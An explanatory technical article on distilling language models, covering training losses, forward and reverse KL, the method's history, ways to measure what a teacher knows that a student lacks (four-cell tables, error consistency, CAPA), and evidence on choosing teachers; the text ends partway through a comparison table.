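# Training a Language Model on Another Model's Outputs: When It Adds Knowledge and When It Makes Models Alike

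## What training on another model's outputs involves

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs can be text, probabilities or scores. The teacher is usually the larger or stronger model, but some methods use a copy of the student. Developers distil to get a small model that is cheap to run and behaves like a big one, to merge several specialist models into one, or to avoid paying people to write training examples.

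### Tokens, training stages and families

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and the vocabulary is the full list of them. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

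$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes three stages of training. Pretraining teaches language, broad reasoning and world knowledge. Mid-training adds knowledge of a domain, such as code or medical records. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or working through a maths problem. Fine-tuning means any further training after pretraining. It can use worked examples or reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for the good ones.

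A model family is a series of releases from one developer that share a tokenizer and much of their training recipe. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, includes models with 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. Because two Qwen3 models split a sentence into the same tokens, a developer can compare their probabilities token by token. When two models have different tokenizers, their probabilities don't line up and direct matching becomes infeasible, as Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. Their student came from Qwen3 and their teacher was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so they trained the student on the teacher's text.

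### Three training signals

Take a vocabulary of three words and the prompt "The quickest way across the city is by". The teacher gives "train" a probability of 0.50, "bus" 0.49 and "camel" 0.01. The untrained student gives them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Training lowers a number called the loss, and the three signals differ in how they compute it. (All logarithms here are natural.)

Hard-label distillation uses the teacher's text. The teacher writes an answer ŷ and the developer fine-tunes the student to predict it:

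$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

If the teacher wrote "train", the student's loss is −log 0.40 = 0.916, and it falls towards zero as the student's probability for "train" rises. The student can't learn from that one example that the teacher gave "bus" nearly the same probability. It needs many draws to learn the near-even split, and about one draw in a hundred will push it towards "camel". The method is convenient because the developer needs only text, which any chatbot's commercial interface supplies.

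This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Yan and colleagues derive it from the aim of matching the teacher's distribution over whole answers. They drop the part of the objective that depends only on the teacher, which leaves a sum over every possible answer. There are far too many answers to list, so they replace the sum with a single sampled answer and get the formula above. That answer may hold only a small share of the teacher's probability. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the approximation for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, using the most probable answer found by a search. In their German–English experiments, that answer held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

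Soft-label distillation uses the whole list of probabilities. At each position the student tries to match the teacher's distribution q:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_a q(a)\, \log p_S(a)$$

In this example, the soft-label loss is 0.50 × 0.916 + 0.49 × 0.916 + 0.01 × 1.609 = 0.923. The hard-label loss would average to the same figure over many draws from the teacher, so the two signals have the same target at any given position. Soft labels give that figure in a single calculation, without sampling noise. To use them, the developer must be able to read the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher's and student's vocabularies must match.

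A setting called temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 2, the teacher's probability for "camel" rises from 1% to 6.6%, which makes the ranking among unlikely words easier for the student to learn.

Both methods normally train the student on text it didn't generate. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and one early mistake can lead to contexts its training never covered. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this concern to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate at each step could, in the worst case, produce a total error that grew with the square of the sequence length.

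On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write. The teacher then scores each token of the student's text, and the loss at each token is the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$\ell_t = \log p_S(\hat{y}_t) - \log p_T(\hat{y}_t)$$

If the student writes "camel", the loss is log(0.20/0.01) = 3.00, a heavy penalty. The loss for "train" is log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22, a mild encouragement, because the teacher assigns "train" a slightly higher probability than the student does.

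In a real example from Thinking Machines, a small student model tried to solve a puzzle about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but barely penalised the wrong final number, which was predictable from the text before it. RL that checks only the final answer would have marked the whole attempt wrong without locating the mistake.

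A penalty on "camel" does not indicate which word would be better. Song and Zheng note that the update raises every other word's raw score in proportion to the probability the student already gives that word, so a good word that the student gives almost no probability gets almost no direct help. One remedy is to compare more than the sampled token. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe versions that use the student's top few candidates or the full vocabulary, which requires more memory or more teacher queries.

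### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q it is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it changes if P and Q swap places. In distillation, forward KL puts the teacher first and reverse KL puts the student first. For the student above, taking the three words in order, forward KL is 0.112 + 0.099 − 0.030 = 0.181. This equals the soft-label loss (0.923) minus the teacher's own uncertainty (0.742), which training cannremove. Reverse KL is −0.089 − 0.081 + 0.599 = 0.429, which is also the on-policy token loss averaged over what the student would write.

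The choice of direction decides which kind of imperfect student looks better. Compare that student, now A, with a student B that has settled on the train:

| | train | bus | camel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Forward KL weights each gap by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for missing something the teacher does often. It therefore favours A, which keeps both sensible answers but mentions camels far too often. Reverse KL weights each gap by the student's probability, so the heavy penalty is for doing something the teacher would rarely do. This favours B, even though B almost never mentions the bus. Thinking Machines count this "mode-seeking" as a strength, because the student commits to one good behaviour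 instead of spreading itself over several mediocre ones, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants varied answers.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the student can't match the teacher perfectly, as is usually the case with a small student. If it could, both divergences would be zero. The direction of the KL is a separate choice from the source of the training text, so a developer can apply forward KL to text the student wrote. However, "on-policy distillation" now usually implies reverse KL.

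### A short history

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Their models classified images and speech sounds. They argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, a good classifier gives a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network trained the usual way made 146 test errors, and its large teacher made 67. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities.

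In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

Kim and Rush applied the idea to text a year later. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained a student on the translations. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. When choosing words one at a time, it beat a baseline trained without distillation by 4.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

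Distillation became widely known in 2023, when academics and hobbyists began to imitate OpenAI's models. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) created Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The total cost was less than $600. When five of the researchers compared the two models' outputs blind, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

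Within months, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published a rebuttal, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter base model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time.

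This paper's results don't show that distillation copies only style, though people often cite it as proof of that. When the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 question–answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. The student models were also weak by later standards, and were trained on at most 150 million tokens of imitation data.

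In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1, a model that had learned to reason at length mainly through RL on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned other developers' models on about 800,000 samples from R1, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), these students were Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek compared this distillation with running the same large-scale RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. Distillation worked better, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also records. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 students reached 55.5% and 69.7% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition.

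Yan and colleagues name fourteen open projects that later copied or extended the recipe. This doesn't necessarily refute the 2023 paper, because the base models were better, the training text was longer and the test was mathematics instead of recall of facts. The comparison can't show which of those differences mattered.

Large developers then adopted on-policy distillation in their own training pipelines. The Qwen3 team started from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on the same AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. This saving depends on having a good teacher that is already trained. Thinking Machines reproduced the pattern with their own tools, going from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

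Li and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 as further adopters, and the primer *Knowledge Distillation* describes a version with several teachers as part of the recipe for DeepSeek V4. By July 2026 the method was standard; for example, Miles, an open training framework described by LMSYS (2026), offers it alone or combined with ordinary task rewards. The method does not always work, particularly when teacher and student reason differently.

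### How models become related

A model's lineage is everything it inherits from other models: starting weights, data written by a teacher model, and labels or scores that a model made. Labels and scores are easy to overlook. For example, DeepSeek trained a reward model for R1 to score answers for helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by its earlier model, V3.

Shared starting weights are the most direct connection between models. Li and colleagues, for example, use a mathematics model called Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as a teacher. It began as one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning text to make a 7-billion-parameter student. Skywork added only the last round of RL.

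In deliberate distillation, the teacher and student may share no weights. Distillation is called cross-model whenever the student does not start from the teacher's own weights. Deliberate distillation often happens within one company. For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling reasoning ability from an R1-series model into the general-purpose V3. It also happens between companies, and some developers have accused rivals of doing it without permission.

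In the remaining route, a developer can train on another model's outputs without deciding to. People post chatbot answers online, and those answers end up in the pretraining data of later models. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues were able to collect tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations without querying OpenAI's interface. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that web pages in the training data of R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI models.

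Most models combine these routes. Alpaca started from LLaMA's weights and was trained on text generated by text-davinci-003, so a trait it shared with either model might have come from that model, or from web pages that both models were trained on.

A student can become more like its teacher without learning anything useful from it. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been distilled from R1 and then improved at mathematics through further RL. They trained it by on-policy distillation, using as the teacher R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which scored slightly higher. The small model lost its gains from RL and fell back to roughly its earlier level. Using its own weaker, pre-RL version as the teacher had the same result. On the text the small model wrote, the two teachers were nearly indistinguishable, and the 7-billion-parameter model's higher score made no difference.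 The practical question before a distillation run is therefore whether the student will gain the teacher's knowledge or mainly become more like it.

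## Measuring what the teacher knows that the student does not

A developer can find out much of what the teacher knows that the student does not before training, by giving both models the same test and comparing their answers question by question. Overall scores aren't enough, because if both models score 80%, the teacher may be right on most of the questions the student misses or on hardly any of them.

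### The four-cell test

On any question, both models are right, only the teacher is right, only the student is right, or both are wrong. The questions that only the teacher gets right show its complementary knowledge. Suppose both models score 80% on a 100-question test. If their errors are independent, the teacher is right on 80% of the student's 20 errors, which is 16 questions. If they share 15 errors, the teacher is right on only 5 of the student's 20.

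| | Independent errors | 15 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Only teacher right | 16 | 5 |
| Only student right | 16 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |

A student that learned to answer every question in the "only teacher right" cell and forgot nothing would score 96% if errors were independent and 85% if they were shared. An exact copy of the teacher would score 80% in both cases, because it would get as many questions newly wrong as newly right.

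The gap between the two models' scores equals the number of questions only the teacher gets right minus the number only the student gets right, so it doesn't show how large either number is. A weaker teacher can therefore still be right where the student is wrong. Suppose the student gets 80 of 100 questions right and the teacher gets 70, with errors independent of the student's. The teacher is right on 14 of the 20 questions the student gets wrong. But it is wrong on 24 of the 80 the student gets right, so the student has to learn from it selectively.

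The test needs correct answers to mark against, because the distillation loss measures only how closely the student matches the teacher. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove this for a simplified neural network, where the correct output depends partly on a factor the teacher can't represent. Strengthening that factor raised the student's true error but didn't affect how well the student learned to match the teacher.

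The same table can also compare the trained student with a version trained without a teacher. *LinguDistill* (2026) does this for a vision-language model on the ScienceQA test. The distilled model got 854 questions right that a fine-tuned baseline missed, and missed 498 that the baseline got right. The overall score, which rose by 8.39 points, doesn't show those losses.

### Error consistency and CAPA

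With many candidate pairs, it helps to have one number for how far two models' errors overlap. Raw agreement won't do, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes this chance agreement:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \text{acc}_1\,\text{acc}_2 + (1-\text{acc}_1)(1-\text{acc}_2)$$

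Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the example with 15 shared errors, c_obs is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90 and c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Error consistency is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69, compared with 0 for independent errors.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give this number a concrete meaning. When two models are equally accurate, a value of 0.69 is what would result if one of them copied the other's result, right or wrong, on 69% of questions and answered independently on the rest. (No actual copying need have taken place.)

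This reading fails when the accuracies differ, because the mismatch puts a cap on error consistency. Suppose a teacher scores 95% and a student 60%. Even if the student shares every one of the teacher's errors, error consistency can't exceed 0.15. A low value between a strong teacher and a weak student may therefore reflect nothing more than the gap in their scores. The size b of the "only teacher right" cell, as a share of all questions, is still recoverable from the published figures:

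$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-k)(1-c_{\text{exp}}) + \text{acc}_{T} - \text{acc}_{S}\right]$$

Small tests give noisy results. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 questions. They recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing the same number of questions from the test at random, with replacement, and recalculating the value each time. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The raw counts in each cell are just as uncertain. Finding 5 "only teacher right" questions out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

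Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a refinement called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the same form as error consistency:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

For a multiple-choice test D, where question x has the set of options O(x), the two terms are

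$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

The observed term is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected term uses p̄, the average probability a model gives to the correct option, and assumes that independent models spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

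CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while error consistency counts them as agreement. Suppose the 100 questions have four options each and, to set probabilities aside, that each model is certain of its answer. If both models choose the same wrong option on all 15 shared errors, CAPA is 0.71. If they choose different wrong options on 10 of the 15, CAPA falls to 0.42, while error consistency stays at 0.69. The lower CAPA means that the models share fewer misconceptions, not that the teacher has more correct answers to give, since the "only teacher right" cell holds 5 questions in both cases.

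CAPA also takes confidence into account. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions of two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong. Error consistency is therefore 1, its maximum, while CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / 0.495, or 0.21.

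Because CAPA is calculated from probabilities, it can be low even for identical models if they are uncertain. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0. Anyone estimating a possible gain should therefore report the four cells alongside the CAPA score.

### Complementary knowledge in image models

The broadest search for complementary knowledge used image classifiers. In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) formed 466 random teacher–student pairs from 301 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each pair they measured the share of validation images that only the teacher classified correctly. The share was large when the teacher was the better model. It fell as teachers got weaker but levelled off at around 2%, even for teachers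 up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the student. For randomised networks the share was about 0.03%, so guessing can't explain the result.

A weak teacher's advantages were concentrated in a few classes. The classes with the most complementary knowledge were also nearly twice as similar in meaning as average. A model that is worse overall can therefore still be better on a particular group of subjects.

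Getting this knowledge into a student that was already trained was harder. Roth and colleagues tested 400 teacher-student pairs on a tenth of ImageNet, and plain distillation improved the student only 32.5% of the time. It pulls the student towards the teacher on every image, including those where the student was right and the teacher wrong, so in most pairs the student lost more than it gained. Adding the ordinary classification loss, which rewards the correct label, raised the typical success rate to just over 40%. Repeatedly averaging the student's new weights into a slow-moving copy raised it to 80%, but this limited the student's learning equally on all images, including those where the teacher was better.

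Splitting the data worked best, raising the success rate to 92.5%. For each image, the researchers compared the probabilities that the teacher and a frozen copy of the original student gave to the correct class. They then trained the student on the output of whichever model gave the higher probability.

A version that needs no correct labels assigns each image to whichever model is more confident. It did about as well on average, but its results varied more. In the pairs checked, it assigned to the teacher 72% of the images that only the teacher got right and 9% of those that only the student got right.

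The gains were small. On the full ImageNet data, each of eight students gained 0.15 to 0.65 points on average across four teachers, compared with −0.51 to 0.33 under plain distillation. One student, a ConvNeXt model with 84.57% accuracy, gained 0.26 points from a teacher 4.8 points weaker. The "only teacher right" cell is an upper limit on what a student can gain, and even a careful method achieved only part of that gain.

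*Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2025) followed this up by letting both models learn at once. On each image, the model that gives the correct class a higher probability teaches the other, and the roles shift as the models improve. Both models improved in all 11 pairs, and 19 of the 22 gains were larger than with the earlier method.

One pair consisted of two vision transformers with accuracies of 78.8% and 75.5%. Before training, exactly one of the two was right on 12.5% of images, and the published figures imply that the weaker model alone was right on about 4.6%. Training raised the stronger model's accuracy by 0.8 points, but it also reduced the differences that made the transfer useful. Afterwards, exactly one model was right on 10.1% of images, and the average correlation between their internal features had risen from 0.68 to 0.75.

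Some of the improvement may have come from the labels instead of the partner. Jain and colleagues included an ordinary classification loss in their own method but left it out when they ran the earlier method for comparison. In one case the stronger model became more accurate than an average of the two original models' predictions, which is hard to attribute entirely to a partner almost 4 points weaker.

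All of this evidence comes from vision. In the ImageNet experiments, each image has one correct label from a fixed list, and a method can use a single probability to decide which model to trust. A language model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, and which model is more reliable may change partway through. The results make it plausible that a weaker language model has something to teach a stronger one, but they don't show how much.

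### The weak-to-strong experiment

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using a design by Collin Burns and colleagues called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, which are used to train a larger model. The larger model often ends up better at the task than the small one.

The experiment paired each of four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 two-choice language tasks, for a total of 180 training runs. The teacher trained on one half of 10,000 examples and labelled the other half for the student. The student's loss also gave some weight to its own confident predictions, so the student wasn't only imitating the teacher.

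"Weak" refers to size here. The students started at an average of 75.1%, and the teachers, which had already trained on each task, averaged 4.1 points higher. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' average by 7.4 points, putting them 3.3 points above their teachers.

The gain was larger where teacher and student had been less similar at the outset, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and the gain. Much of this came from differences in accuracy. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation (0.35 squared). The drop is unsurprising, since Klein and colleagues point out that CAPA, like error consistency, depends on accuracy.

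To see where the gain came from, the researchers needed to separate complementary knowledge from elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the student already had. They trained a second copy of each large model on correct labels, as an estimate of what elicitation alone could achieve. Then they sorted the test questions by whether this "elicited" model and the weak teacher were right, and measured the accuracy of the student that had learned from the teacher:

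| | Elicited model right | Elicited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher right | about 97% | 42.2% |
| Weak teacher wrong | 71.9% | about 12% |

The 71.9% is evidence of elicitation, because the student got most of those questions right even though the teacher got them wrong. The 42.2% is evidence of complementary knowledge, because the teacher was right on those questions and the elicited model was wrong. On the training examples, the figures were about 56% and 59%, so the student had fitted its teacher's labels about as readily as it had drawn on its own ability. On new questions, it relied more on its own ability.

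Not all of the 42.2% is transferred knowledge. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different half of the correct labels changed 10% to 11% of predictions, and when a question has two options, changing a wrong answer always makes it correct. They attribute the 12% in the "both wrong" cell mostly to this kind of luck. Subtracting that 12% leaves about 30 of the 42.2 points. But 12% may be too low an estimate of luck, since questions both models miss are probably harder than questions only one misses. A better check would be to train another large model on the other half of the correct labels, without a teacher, and count how many of these questions it gets right.

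The researchers also argue that students could gain more than the 11.2 points of accuracy they gained from training on correct labels, which earlier work had treated as the maximum. The gain would be 14.1 points if a student could be right whenever either the elicited model or the teacher was right.

That second ceiling is a poor measure of what the teacher knows. The elicited model was wrong on 13.7% of questions, and the teacher answered some of these correctly (the "only teacher right" cell), which added 2.9 points. With only two options per question, random guessing would have been right on about half of them and added almost 7 points. The trained student's accuracy on the "only teacher right" cell is much stronger evidence of what the teacher knows.

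The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the correlation to be causal, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is. Similarity varied mainly between tasks and little between model pairs on the same task, so the result is better evidence about which tasks will benefit than about which teacher to pick. The researchers also dropped three weaker teachers after finding that some students trained on them got worse, so the correlation covers only teachers that had already passed a basic test of usefulness.

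Theory offers some support, but through a different mechanism. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) analyses a linear model in which most of the error comes from noise. Where the teacher relies on features the student lacks, the student inherits only a fraction d/N of the teacher's noise. Here d is the dimension of the student's features and N is the number of examples the teacher labels, so the inherited noise approaches zero as N grows. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, tie the student's advantage over its teacher to how much the two still disagree after training, and extend that result to classification. In both accounts, the student does better than its teacher by not copying the teacher's mistakes. Dissimilar pairs could therefore do well even if the teacher has no complementary knowledge to pass on.

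### Separating knowledge from luck

A developer shouldn't take one correct answer as proof of knowledge, because a teacher can guess correctly, as the coin-flipping teacher did. In the earlier example with 15 shared errors, the teacher correctly answered 5 of the 20 questions the student got wrong. If those questions had four options each, a teacher guessing at random would also have answered 5 correctly on average.

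To tell knowledge from lucky guesses, the developer can have the teacher answer each question many times, say 32, at a temperature that lets its answers vary. On a four-option question, a teacher guessing at random is right about 8 times out of 32 and reaches 16 less than 1% of the time. A teacher that is right 30 times probably knows the answer. The developer also needs to shuffle the options between attempts, because otherwise a model that always picks B when unsure will be right all 32 times whenever B is correct. The final count should use fresh samples, since questions selected for one correct answer will include some that the teacher guessed correctly.

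Sampling the student repeatedly tests whether it could already do the task. If its most likely answer is wrong but 6 of 32 sampled answers are correct, training may only need to make correct answers more frequent. Researchers often report Pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts. This is useful for open-ended answers, which are hard to get right by chance, but useless for multiple choice, where random guessing among four options will succeed at least once in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time. Failing all 32 attempts doesn't prove that the student lacks the ability, because a student with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 32 about 72% of the time.

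Researchers disagree about whether Pass@k results show that on-policy distillation teaches a model new abilities or elicits abilities it already had. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) cites evidence for both views. The Qwen3 team found that on-policy distillation raised Pass@64 on mathematics while RL from the same starting point did not, which suggests new ability. In other studies, the undistilled model matched or beat the distilled one when both had enough attempts, which suggests elicitation.

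*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) analyzes answers sentence by sentence. It compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student assign to each sentence the distilled student wrote. If a sentence is much more likely under the teacher than under the original student, the method attributes it to the teacher. Other sentences come mainly from the student. Still others were already likely under both models, and distillation may or may not have made them more likely. The original student may have been able to produce even a sentence attributed to the teacher, though with low probability.

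Tang and Yang avoided most of these uncertainties by controlling what each model knew. Their "facts" were random tables that turn pairs of digits into other digits, with no pattern to work out. Each question required four lookups, so a random guess had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The student learned 20 tables and how to apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. One teacher then learned five more tables. Another used only the tables the student already knew, but learned to solve branching calculations, which require storing a result and combining it with another later.

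In each case, nearly the whole test fell into the "only teacher right" cell. With Qwen3-4B, for example, each teacher scored 100% on its own speciality, where the student had scored close to zero. But the gains from on-policy distillation with reverse KL differed greatly. Averaged over four models, students scored 79.1% on branching structures that neither they nor their teacher had trained on, but only 13.1% on single questions about the new tables. When every step of a chain needed a new table, they scored 0.5%. Switching to forward KL restored much of the factual learning, so the training signal had been limiting how much of the teacher's knowledge the students learned. The four-cell test can't predict this because it measures what the teacher knows that the student does not, rather than how well a given method transfers that knowledge.

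The experiment also included a control in which the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. Those students scored 0.7% on the new branching structures and 0.03% on the new tables. The low scores are reassuring for these tasks, but the control is a weak test because a student that already matches its teacher has a distillation loss of zero and nothing to learn.

Ordinary reasoning tasks need a tougher control, one that tries to improve the student without a teacher. Song and Zheng note that a student can improve through changes in its spread of answers that don't depend on accurate scores from a teacher. Tang and Yang describe how Ding and Zhang matched the reasoning gains of on-policy distillation without a teacher, by suppressing the tokens to which the student gave low probability. If a developer can get the same improvement that way, the student didn't need the teacher's knowledge,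 however many questions only the teacher had answered correctly.

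## Choosing one teacher or several

A teacher that knows a great deal the student doesn't can still write solutions that teach the student little. In hard-label distillation, the student learns from the whole written solution, but the teacher's test score usually depends only on the final answer. A strong teacher may reach that answer in a few lines, leaving out steps that a weaker model would have to write down. The student then learns to skip those steps without being able to work them out on its own.

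A student model may learn less from a very capable teacher than from a weaker one closer to its own level, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions from 15 teachers to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The student of the most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, reached 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student. Across all the teachers and sampling temperatures, the correlation between teacher and student accuracy was only 0.11. The student's test accuracy was still rising with more passes through the data, so overtraining wasn't the cause.

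The term "capacity gap" is a label for this pattern, not an explanation. Strong teachers often differ from weak ones in the length, layout and phrasing of their text as well as in ability, and any of these differences could make their text harder to learn from.

### QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers

The best-known example comes from OpenThoughts, a project that builds open training data for reasoning models. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, June 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 31,600 solutions, changing only the teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, on several tests, including by 8 points on hard science questions and 23 on Indian engineering entrance problems. But QwQ-32B was the better teacher. Its students averaged 44.2% over eight tests of maths, code and science, whether they trained on code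 or maths questions. R1's students averaged 42.3% with code questions and 41.6% with maths. The standard errors were 0.4 to 0.5 points.

These averages include some losses. When trained on maths questions, QwQ's student scored 6.8 points higher on maths tests but 4.0 points lower on code. When trained on code questions, it scored higher on code and maths but 1.9 points lower on science.

Two months later, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, reported almost the reverse. They took a fixed set of OpenThoughts questions, collected solutions from three teachers and fine-tuned models on them:

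| Student's test | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 62.7% | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 53.1% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench V5 (code) | 44.4% | 50.9% | 53.1% |

They concluded that teacher quality is a bottleneck and that QwQ gave the weakest results. The claim about QwQ is too strong, since it beat the original R1 on AIME 2025.

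Much of the apparent conflict comes from R1-0528, an updated R1 that Guha and colleagues didn't test. With the original R1, which both teams used, Klear-Reasoner's maths results are split, and the real disagreement is about code. Filtering probably doesn't explain that disagreement, because neither team's final recipe discarded wrong solutions. Guha and colleagues found no filter that clearly beat keeping everything. Su and colleagues found that including wrong solutions lowered AIME 2024 scores from 45.0% to 40.2% when the questions were easy, but raised them from 45.6% to 47.3% when the questions were hard. Most of their questions were hard, so they kept the wrong solutions.

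The students also differed. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Each experiment used only one student, so we can't tell how much this difference mattered. A benchmark score alone isn't enough to choose a teacher, and a ranking of teachers found with one student may not hold for another.

### Fifty-five teacher–student pairs

A much larger comparison followed in January 2026. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired 11 teachers with five students. Every teacher solved the same 5,000 maths problems three times, and the researchers trained each student separately on each of the resulting sets. The table gives average scores on four maths tests for eight of the teachers and three of the students:

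| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 28.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 27.1 |
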